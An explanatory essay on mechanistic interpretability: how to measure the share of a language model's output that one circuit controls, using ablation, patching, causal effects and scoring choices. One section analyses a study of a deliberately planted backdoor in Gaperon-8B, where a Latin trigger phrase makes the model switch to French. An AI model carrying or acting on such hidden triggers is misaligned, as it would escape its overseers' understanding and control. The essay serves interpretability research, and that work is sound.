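# Measuring how much of a neural network's output one circuit controls

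## Circuits, interventions and what a share of control would mean

A neural network is a long chain of numerical operations whose settings come from training, not from a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm those settings implement. They often claim that one part of a network, which they call a circuit, does one job, such as copying a name or recalling which city a building stands in. Such a claim doesn't specify how much of the network's success at that job comes from the circuit and how much comes from everything else. To find out, experimenters usually overwrite the circuit's internal values while the network runs, or overwrite everything except the circuit, and measure how far the output moves. The circuit's causal share is the change credited to it divided by the full size of the behavior or by some other stated total.

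Measuring a circuit's share of control would help with a question from the debate about learned optimizers. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. They worried that training might produce such a network with an objective its developers never intended. The alternative was a network of "highly-tuned heuristics", which they thought training generally favored for many models of the time. They based the distinction on internal structure, not behavior (a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything), and applied it to the whole network, not to a "subagent" inside it. But a network could also be mostly heuristics and contain one small part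 that plans or searches. How much that part matters depends on how much of the behavior it controls. If it controls 2% of what the network does on the inputs of interest, its objective is probably a minor concern, but if it controls 80%, the network is a planner for most purposes.

Language models do seem to plan in a modest way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found representations of candidate rhyme words, such as "rabbit", before the second line began. Suppressing these representations made other rhymes, such as "habit", much more common. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) then found evidence of the same kind of planning in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Representing a rhyme word in advance is far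 from search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but it leaves open how much of a model's output such planning controls.

### The transformer as a running sum

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each position a vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes only the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the accumulating vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and layers pass information to one another only through it.

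Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add vectors to each token's stream. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the streams of some tokens, weighted by how strongly it attends to each, and writing to the stream of another. An MLP transforms the vector at one position at a time. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that the attention layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs. A component is any part whose output an experimenter can read and overwrite, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer. Its activation is the value it outputs on a given input.

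After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which yields one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the model converts them into probabilities for the next token. With x₀ for the original encoding, h₁ to hₙ for the component outputs, σ for the rescaling factor and W for the matrix:

logits = (x₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) · W / σ

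McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that the logits are linear in the component outputs if σ keeps its value from the run. Each component then adds a definite amount to each token's logit. I suspect much of the appeal of causal shares comes from this equation, since a sum ought to divide among its terms. But later components read the stream that earlier ones write to, so changing h₃ may also change h₇.

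### Who got the drink

The standard example is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the subject of the second clause, and the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The task suits this kind of research because a simple procedure can solve it, by finding the names, removing any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains.

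Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behavior. For IOI they describe a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps. Duplicate Token Heads respond at the second "John" and signal the repetition. S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to turn later heads' attention away from John. Name Mover Heads copy whichever name they attend to, now mostly Mary, toward the output. The circuit includes only 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position, but that figure excludes the MLPs, which they left running throughout. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so any share they assign to the 26 heads depends on the MLPs also running.

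To measure a circuit's share of control, an experimenter needs a score, a single number that represents the behavior. The usual choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the task. The two results need not conflict, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word above both. Wang and colleagues found that the mean probability of the right name was 49%.

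To give the score a baseline, researchers pair a clean prompt, which elicits the behavior, with a corrupted prompt, a near-copy that does not. For IOI, the corrupted prompt might be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats and nothing in the sentence favors Mary over John, so the logit difference between those two names should be near zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that such a pair reveals only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The comparison misses any part of the model that detects that a name should come next, because that part behaves the same way on both prompts.

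### Setting a value by hand

Overwriting an activation corresponds exactly to an intervention in a structural causal model. Such a model consists of background conditions, which come from outside, and further variables, each with a function that computes its value from the variables that feed into it. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, writes do(X = x) for an intervention that replaces X's function with the constant x. Variables upstream of X keep their values, and those downstream are recomputed from the new value.

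McGrath and colleagues apply this to a transformer with almost no changes. The prompt supplies the background conditions, the activations and logits are the variables, and the network's computation graph is the causal graph. They add that they are not claiming the network itself reasons about causes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) had brought the idea into language-model research a few years earlier, using Pearl's definitions to measure how much of a model's gender bias flows through particular components. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) have since argued in *Causal Abstraction* that most of the field's methods, including patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis, can be expressed in one causal language.

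A network is in some ways a far better subject for this theory than a patient. Pearl discusses a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate the drug's own effect, a doctor would have to treat each patient while holding aspirin at the dose that patient would have taken untreated. That requires observing the same person both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. With a network, the experimenter can run the same prompt twice. McGrath and colleagues note that the network's causal model is fully known and that every variable can be inspected. But a network has an enormous number of parameters with no obvious meaning, and nobody has settled which groupings of them are the right units to intervene on.

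### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a component Z has the value z in a normal run, and an experimenter changes it to z′. The total effect is the resulting change in the score when everything downstream of Z recomputes freely:

total effect = score with do(Z = z′) − score in the normal run

To measure the direct effect of Z, the experimenter sets Z to z′ and holds every other component at its value from the normal run, so the change can reach the output only through what Z itself writes there. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter gives the components between Z and the output the values they would have had under z′, while the output still receives the old value z from Z. In the IOI circuit, the Name Mover Heads are at the end of the circuit and have large direct effects. The S-Inhibition Heads work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, so their effect is largely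 indirect.

Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also lowers the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancy, because pregnancy also raises it. A study that measured only the total effect could find little change in risk and miss the direct hazard.

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but not always in other systems. In an example from Pearl's paper, a patient uses aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. Giving the drug while holding aspirin at its untreated level of zero does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. Giving the aspirin without the drug also does nothing, assuming aspirin has no effect on its own, so the indirect effect is zero too. Yet the total effect is a full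 recovery. Pearl's general result is that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from treated to untreated. Here, taking the drug away while the aspirin stays removes the whole benefit, and subtracting that negative effect from an indirect effect of zero gives the full recovery.

Researchers asked what share of an effect runs through a particular pathway before anyone applied the question to neural networks. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts how the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland asked in 1992 what "fraction" of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks runs through pathways other than high blood pressure. The direct and indirect fractions sum to one only if the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

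Papers differ in how they use the terms "indirect effect" and "total effect". Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use "indirect effect" for the change in output when an experimenter overwrites a component and lets the rest of the network respond. McGrath and colleagues call the same quantity, up to sign, the component's total effect. The names differ because Mueller and colleagues trace effects from the prompt, so any effect that passes through a component is indirect, while McGrath and colleagues trace them from the component itself. The second usage is more convenient for asking what a component controls.

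### Necessary and sufficient

Mueller and colleagues trace causal interpretability back to a definition by the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. For circuits, each half of this definition becomes a separate experiment. One tests whether the circuit is necessary by removing it and measuring how much the score drops. The other tests whether the circuit is sufficient by removing everything else and measuring the score that remains.

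Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that a component can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient, and sufficient without being necessary. If two components feed a third that fires only when both are active, each of the two is necessary, because losing either one silences the output, but neither is sufficient. If the third instead fires when at least one of them is active, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. In this second case, the removal test gives each component a 0% share of the behavior, while the test that keeps only one of them gives each a 100% share.

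In the rhyming experiments, a reader can easily mistake one kind of evidence for the other. Maar and colleagues averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the residual stream at a single token near the end of the first line. The second line then tended to end in the new rhyme, at rates comparable to the model's usual rate of correct rhyming, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. This is good evidence that changing the activation at that token can redirect the rhyme. It doesn't show how well the model would still rhyme if it lost whatever information the token normally carries.

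### A network small enough to check by hand

In a real model nobody knows the right answer in advance, which makes it hard to tell whether a method has gone wrong. A made-up network with three components avoids the problem. Its input is a signal s, equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and its components compute:

- A = 4s
- B = s × max(0, 3 − A)
- C = 2s

The score is A + B + C. Component B is a backup that outputs nothing when A is 3 or more and makes up part of the difference when A is below 3. McGrath and colleagues use an even simpler model of this kind, in which the backup makes up the whole difference.

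"Removing" A here means setting it to 0, which is also its value on the corrupted prompt. Other replacement values can give different answers.

| Run | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean prompt, A set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Clean prompt, A set to 0, B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clean prompt, A left at 4, B set to 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

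The second and third rows show how an intervention differs from an observation. Setting A to 0 by hand leaves s at 1, and the score is 5. Someone who just watched the network would see A at 0 only on corrupted prompts, where the score is always 0, and might wrongly conclude that the score depends entirely on A.

The last three rows give the effects of removing A. The total effect is 5 − 6 = −1, the direct effect is 2 − 6 = −4, and the indirect effect, which runs through B, is 9 − 6 = +3. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the score is the sum of what A and B write.

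A controls two thirds of the 6 points if we count the 4 it writes, but one sixth if we count the 1 point lost when we remove it.

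## Choosing the behavior, the inputs and the score

Before overwriting any activation, an experimenter has to choose which behavior to measure, which prompts to use, and how to score the network's success. The invented network has one clean prompt and a given score, so these choices are already made. In a real language model, each choice can change a circuit's share even if the circuit stays the same.

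### From a behavior to a number

IOI is easy to score because the sentence names two people and only one is the right answer. Other behaviors are harder to score. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studies anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a later estimate toward it. The paper turns 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, and its score is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matches the irrelevant number.

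They then checked whether this score tracked the behavior. For each question, they computed how far the irrelevant number shifted the model's expected answer and correlated that shift with the fall in the score. Across four models and both low and high numbers, the rank correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. At 0.75, a circuit that controls most of the score probably controls much of the anchoring too. The correlation was 0.18 for the instruction-tuned Llama model with high numbers, so in that case a circuit's share of the score is only weak evidence of its share of the anchoring.

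### One circuit, 67% or 0.67%

Suppose a network scores 6 on every prompt. On 1% of prompts, one circuit supplies 4 of the 6 points. On the other 99%, other components supply all 6. An experimenter who tests only the first group finds that the circuit supplies 4/6 of the score, or 67%. One who averages over all prompts finds that it supplies 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 points out of 6, or 0.67%.

Both figures are correct, because a circuit's share depends on the distribution of inputs. The 0.67% is the right figure for estimating how much average performance would suffer without the circuit, while the 67% is more useful if the concern is what the network does on those rare prompts, especially if a mistake there would be serious. This complicates the earlier suggestion that a planner controlling 2% of a network's behavior is probably a minor concern. The planner could have full control on 2% of prompts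 and none elsewhere, and those could be the prompts that matter.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a real circuit that depends on a rare input. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, planted a harmless backdoor in it during training. When a certain three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) follows English text, the model continues in French 98.9% of the time.

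The experimenters used English prompts with the trigger, without it, and with its nine tokens in random order. The random order tests whether the model responds to the phrase or just to a few Latin tokens. Their score was the average logit of a set of typically French tokens minus the average for a set of typically English ones. The median score was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.7 without it and −0.5 with its tokens scrambled.

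To measure shares, they replaced the trigger's input vectors with random noise, which brought the score back down. They then restored one component at a time to its value from the intact run and measured how much of the gap closed:

share = (score with the component restored − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

The MLP in the last layer closed about 62% of the gap. Attention in layer 17 closed 22%, but with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts. In layers 3 to 6, where attention heads combine the trigger's tokens into one signal, no single head closed more than about 3%, and the top ten together closed 20–25%. When the trigger's tokens were out of order, all 128 heads in those layers had effects near zero.

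These early heads resemble the imagined 1% circuit. Ordinary text almost never contains the phrase, so on a random sample of prompts, the share of the choice between French and English that the heads control through this route would be close to zero. The last MLP is different because it also produces French when the text itself is French. An attacker can add the phrase to any prompt, so its frequency in ordinary text is a poor guide to how much the circuit matters.

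### Changing the words but not the task

With the trigger, changing the input makes the model use a different computation, but changing the input can also lead researchers to a different circuit when the computation stays the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt contained five tokens, then a sixth, then ten distractors, then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. The task stayed the same, but the researchers drew the tokens from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in the training data. A fifth condition mixed all four bands in their natural proportions.

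They searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the connections between components and discards each one whose removal hardly changes the output. They ran the search three times per condition, with fresh samples, on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave them 75 circuits.

The circuits differed mostly because the search was run again on new samples. In the largest model, on average only 37% of the connections that appeared in either of two circuits from different bands appeared in both. For two circuits from the same band, the figure was only 39%. In the smallest model, the figures were 76% and 80%. Word frequency had a real but small effect on which connections the search selected, so the low overlap between bands doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

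The circuits also performed the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. They also copied the residual stream at the final token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. They concluded that the circuits share one mechanism and that the search selects among many interchangeable sets of connections. When they used a different search method, the selected connections were largely different, but circuits still had no consistent advantage on their own bands.

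A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the first token. They kept the six models in which separate ablations confirmed that these two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them. It could still miss a difference in *where* a connection operates, because it includes or excludes each connection at all positions in the prompt together.

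Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in the largest model they tested, the connections common to all five conditions (the strict core) recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the connections found in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. The causal share of "the copying circuit" could therefore be 14% if the term covers only the strict core, or nearly 100% if it also covers those added connections. The strict core's accuracy in this model also rose by 85 percentage points when they preserved every outgoing connection from its components, including connections the search had rejected.

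### What each score hides

The logit difference is only one way to score a model. Experimenters also use the probability of the right answer, accuracy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after an intervention. If P(x) is the original probability of token x and Q(x) its probability afterward, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

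with the sum running over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows as Q takes probability away from tokens that P favored.

In the invented network, A's share differs greatly between these scores. The network's score is the logit difference between a right token and a wrong one, which are the only two tokens in its vocabulary. The clean score of 6 therefore gives the right token a probability of 99.8%, and the corrupted score of 0 gives it 50%. In the table below, A's share is the change caused by removing A, divided by the change from the clean prompt to the corrupted one.

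| Score | A's share, backup B free to respond | A's share, B held at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 17% | 67% |
| Probability of the right token | 0.8% | 23% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0.3% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 0% | 0% |

A's share of the probability is so small because probability hardly changes with the score when the model is confident. Lowering the score from 6 to 5 reduces the probability by 0.4 percentage points, from 5 to 2 by another 11, and from 2 to 0 by another 38. A component that always adds the same amount to a logit therefore gets a large or small share depending on how much the other components have already added. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

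The choice of score can change which part of a model seems responsible for a behavior. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) examined how GPT-2 XL completes factual statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the prompt with random noise and compared the effects of MLPs at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens. The effects at the last token were 1.74 times as large as those at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as large when measured by logit difference.

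Probability is also bad at finding components that push against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two in the IOI task, which Wang and colleagues call Negative Name Mover Heads. Zhang and Nanda looked for them by copying each head's activation from the original prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt, which favored the other name. They flagged heads whose effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average. But the original name had only a 3% probability in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points, and the cutoff was a drop of 2.7 points. One negative head caused a drop of 2.2 points and went undetected. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.05%, and the method missed both heads. Logit difference still found them, since a logit can fall without limit.

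Accuracy changes only when the right answer gains or loses first place. With A removed and B held at 0, the invented network still scores 2, so it still answers correctly and A gets no credit. Removing C next would lower the score to 0 and accuracy to chance, so C would get all the credit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both kinds of score for its IOI experiments and argues that logit difference reflects the success of an intervention better than the fraction of answers that flip. Accuracy is more useful at the end of an investigation, when the question is whether a proposed circuit can do the task by itself.

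KL divergence detects changes that the other scores miss, including the effects of negative components, because it measures any departure from the original output. But it doesn't show the direction of the change, so an intervention that makes the model more confident in the right answer can produce as much divergence as one that makes it less confident. It also counts changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the task.

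Most methodological advice favors logit difference, including that of Zhang and Nanda, Heimersheim and Nanda, and the survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). Logit difference ignores components that raise "Mary" and "John" equally, so it helps explain which name the model picks but not why it picks a name at all. It can also mislead when the corrupted prompt makes the model strongly favor the wrong answer, which is common. An intervention that merely disrupts the model can then lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery of the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two logits separately and computing several scores, since this takes little extra effort.

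### Good on average

A circuit can match a model's average score exactly, for a share of 100%, and still be wrong on every prompt. If the model scores 6 on each of two prompts and the isolated circuit scores 12 on one and 0 on the other, both average 6. This is one reason to look at individual inputs, particularly the ones where the two scores differ most.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) took that approach in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, testing three published circuits: the one for IOI, one that completes a range of years with a later year ("greater-than"), and one that names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation ("docstring"). For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. They kept the circuit's connections at their clean values, set all the others to their values on the corrupted input, and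 computed the KL divergence from the full model's output.

| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The greater-than circuit did best, and its top answer matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs. The worst IOI pairs often involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace). The experimenters suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but become active in romantic ones. If they are right, this is another version of the 1% circuit, found by accident in a dataset with only eight possible objects.

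The test was harsher than the one the circuits' discoverers used. In the original IOI data, the clean and corrupted sentences differed only in the names, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the object and the place differ too. Some of the divergence may therefore come from the circuit receiving information about two different scenes. But the large gap between the average and the worst pairs is hard to dismiss, because the sentences are ordinary.

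Finding rare failures takes many samples. If a circuit matters on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of about 300 lowers that chance to 5%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate the sample size needed to bound a high percentile of the divergence. With 1,282 independent pairs, the 96th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. A comparable bound on the 99.9th percentile, at 99.9% probability, needs 31,236 pairs. Random prompts would almost never contain something like the Latin trigger, so either sample would be unlikely to reveal it, and someone would have to suspect that such an input exists and search for it.

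### Averaging before or after dividing

With more than one prompt, the experimenter must also choose whether to divide the circuit's average score by the full model's average score, or to divide on each prompt and then average the shares. The two methods can give very different results. If the full model scores 10 and 1 on two prompts and the isolated circuit scores 5 and 2, the first method gives a share of about 64%. The second gives 125%, the average of 50% and 200%.

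- Ratio of averages: (5 + 2) / (10 + 1) = 64%
- Average of ratios: (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%

The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the two shares, with weights of 10/11 and 1/11. It measures how much of the model's total score across all prompts the circuit can supply, so it mostly reflects prompts on which the model is confident. The average of ratios weights every prompt equally. In the earlier example of the rare circuit, the two methods give the same result because the full score was 6 on every prompt.

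On the second prompt, the circuit reaches 200% because it scores 2 alone and the other components subtract 1, which leaves the whole model with a score of 1. Results above 100% are quite normal when some components lower the score. If the invented network had a fourth component that wrote −2 on the clean prompt, the network's full score would be 4, and A and C together would write 6, or 150% of it. A alone would write 4, or 100%, even though C and the fourth component also affect the score.

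Full scores near zero make the problem much worse. If the full score on the second prompt were 0.1 instead of 1, the circuit's share there would be 2,000%. The average of ratios would rise to 1,025%, while the ratio of averages would be 69%. The share is undefined when the full score is zero, and its sign flips when the full score is negative. For example, GPT-2 small's logit difference is negative on 0.7% of IOI sentences.

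For this reason, researchers often average over prompts before normalizing. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in language models, does this with logit differences. Owusu and colleagues do the same, then set any share below 0% to 0% and any share above 100% to 100% in their main results. This keeps their summary measure tidy, but it makes a circuit that overshoots the model's score look the same as one that matches it.

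Shares above 100% also appeared in the trigger study, partly because of the corrupted baseline. Kulumba and colleagues ran a prompt with the trigger intact but replaced the activation at its last token with the value from the noise run. At every layer, this removed more than 100% of the gap in the score, because the noisy activation pushed the output further from French than corrupting the whole trigger had. When they corrupted the trigger with common English words instead of noise, the figure was around 95%.

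Changing the baseline also changed the denominator. The median corrupted score was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with common words, so with a clean score of about 5.5, the gaps were roughly 6.4 and 7.9 points. A component that added a fixed 4 points would get 63% of the first gap and 51% of the second. The last MLP's share differed by only about 3 percentage points, so its contribution must have grown with the gap. By contrast, restoring the residual stream at the last token in layer 3 recovered 1% of the gap with noise and 47% with common words. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this difference to later heads, which still had to read the other trigger positions and could get nothing useful from them once noise had replaced their contents.

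## Removing a circuit: ablation and the choice of replacement value

Ablation is the most direct way to measure how much a behavior depends on a circuit. The experimenter records the model's score on the chosen prompts, then runs the prompts again while overwriting the output of every component in the circuit. The drop in score, as a fraction of the original, measures this dependence.

The reverse test overwrites everything outside the circuit. The fraction of the score that remains shows how much of the behavior the circuit can produce without the information the ablation deleted from the rest of the network.

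In the invented network, setting A to 0 leaves 5 of the 6 points, or 83% of the score. Keeping A and setting B and C to 0 leaves 4 points, or 67%. If A and the rest of the network each made a fixed contribution, these two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 150% because B, the backup, contributes only when A is missing. C has no backup, so its figures add up to 100%, with 67% of the score remaining without C and 33% with only C.

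*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores circuits on both tests and measures each from the score that remains when the whole network is under ablation:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score with everything ablated) / (full score − score with everything ablated)

completeness = (score with only the circuit ablated − score with everything ablated) / (full score − score with everything ablated)

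A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. When the replacement value is zero, A and C together have a faithfulness of 1 because they write all 6 points. Their completeness is 0.5 because B still supplies 3 points after both are removed. A full account of this network must therefore include B, even though B writes nothing on the clean prompt.

### What to write instead

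An ablated component still has to output something, because later components read the stream either way. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between the two simplest options by splitting an attention head's activation into two parts:

activation = average over a reference set of prompts + deviation from that average on this prompt

Zero ablation deletes both the average and the deviation from it, while mean ablation deletes only the deviation. In the IOI task, every sentence calls for a name, so a head's average output could make the model more likely to produce a name. Zeroing the head would remove this effect, but replacing its output with the average over IOI sentences would preserve it.

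The main replacement values compare as follows:

| Replacement value | What it deletes | What it leaves | Distance from normal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes | Nothing | Often large, unless the component's output is usually near zero |
| Original value plus noise | Some information about the prompt, and more as the noise grows | A blurred copy of the original | Often large |
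| Mean | Whatever varies across the reference prompts | Whatever those prompts share | Usually modest, though the component may never output its own average |
| Value from another prompt (resampling) | Whatever is particular to this prompt | Whatever the prompts share, plus details of the other prompt | None for the component itself, but its value may clash with the others |
| Best constant (optimal ablation) | Whatever varies across prompts | A constant chosen to do the least damage | Not guaranteed to be small |

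Zeroing a component can hurt performance even if the component has nothing to do with the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual explanation that later components read from the same stream, so removing one contribution can give them inputs unlike any they normally receive. In its experiments, maintaining good performance with zero ablation required keeping more components.

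Adding noise has a different problem, which is that the noisy value still depends on the original one. Experimenters often add noise to the input vectors of certain tokens, as in the study of the Latin trigger, and let the disturbance spread through the network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this a partial ablation because of that dependence. On a set of factual questions, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the subject of each question lowered this to 12.3%, and replacing the subject with a trained constant lowered it further, to 8.7%, so the noise had probably left some information about the subject in place.

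Noise can also give a component a negative share. Suppose an experimenter adds 3 to A on half of the runs and subtracts 3 on the other half. When A is 7, the score is 9. When A is 1, B outputs 2 and the score is 5. The average is 7, one point above the clean score of 6, so A's share is −17%. Without B, the average would be 6 and A's share would be 0%, no matter how large A's output was.

Mean ablation and resampling both avoid extreme values. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled choice, because the network itself produces every value the experimenter writes in. They also note that mean ablation writes in an average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many activations. The two results can differ a lot in a network with a backup.

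### One component, shares from 2% to 67%

Suppose half the prompts in the reference set carry the signal. A outputs 4 on those and 0 on the others, so its mean is 2. Replacing A's output with 2 in a clean run makes B output 1, and the score falls from 6 to 5, for a share of 17%. Resampling replaces it with 4 half the time, which changes nothing, and with 0 the other half, which lowers the score to 5. The average score is 5.5, for a share of 8%.

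If 90% of the reference prompts carry the signal, the mean rises to 3.6, which is high enough to keep B inactive, and the score falls to 5.6. Resampling now substitutes 0 only a tenth of the time, so the average score is 5.9.

| Replacement for A | Average score | Share of the full score | Share of what ablating everything removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 17% | 17% |
| Mean, half the prompts carry the signal | 5 | 17% | 33% |
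| Resampling, half carry it | 5.5 | 8% | 17% |
| Mean, 90% carry it | 5.6 | 7% | 67% |
| Resampling, 90% carry it | 5.9 | 2% | 17% |

The last column instead divides by the effect of ablating all three components. When 90% of the prompts carry the signal, mean ablation of all three leaves 5.4 points and removes only 0.6. Mean ablation of A alone removes 0.4 points, or 67% of that effect. This matches A's direct share, because B never responds. Under resampling, the corrected share is 17% for both reference sets, since a set with more signal shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

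When half the reference prompts carry the signal, zero ablation and mean ablation both attribute 17% of the full score to A, but only by coincidence. Under zero ablation, B makes up 3 of A's 4 points. Under mean ablation, the replacement value supplies 2 of them and B supplies 1. If every reference prompt carried the signal, A would output 4 on all of them, so mean ablation and resampling would change nothing and A's share would be 0%.

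### When the choice matters in real models

Zero and mean ablation give similar results for components whose average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compared the damage from the two methods on the 1% of units most responsive to various grammatical rules. In five models with average activations near zero, the results correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) also found no significant difference between zero and mean ablation in a vision model. Almost all of the damage there depended on which neurons the researchers removed rather than on the replacement value.

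The choice of replacement value seems to matter more when an experimenter overwrites more of the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for the docstring task that researchers found by substituting values from corrupted prompts. When they retested these circuits with mean ablation, one still had an accuracy of 0.92, but two from other models had an accuracy of 0.00.

The accuracy of Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits also depended heavily on the replacement value. It was between 0.14 and 0.68 when the rest of the model output its averages, but in the larger models it fell almost to zero when the rest output zeros. With resampling, circuits found using words of a given frequency had a slight advantage on words of that frequency. The advantage wasn't statistically significant with mean ablation and vanished with zero ablation, so it probably came from the resampled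 values.

The test that keeps only the circuit is more prone to this problem because it overwrites almost the whole model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) ran both tests on a language model with GPT-2 small's architecture, using the components that his method identified for each prediction.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
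| Keep only the circuit: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The removal results differ by at most 7 percentage points, but the other results differ by 30. Oskin's explanation is that most of what a model writes at a given position lowers the logit of the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes these contributions and can raise that token's logit above its value in the intact model, which makes the circuit look more capable than it is.

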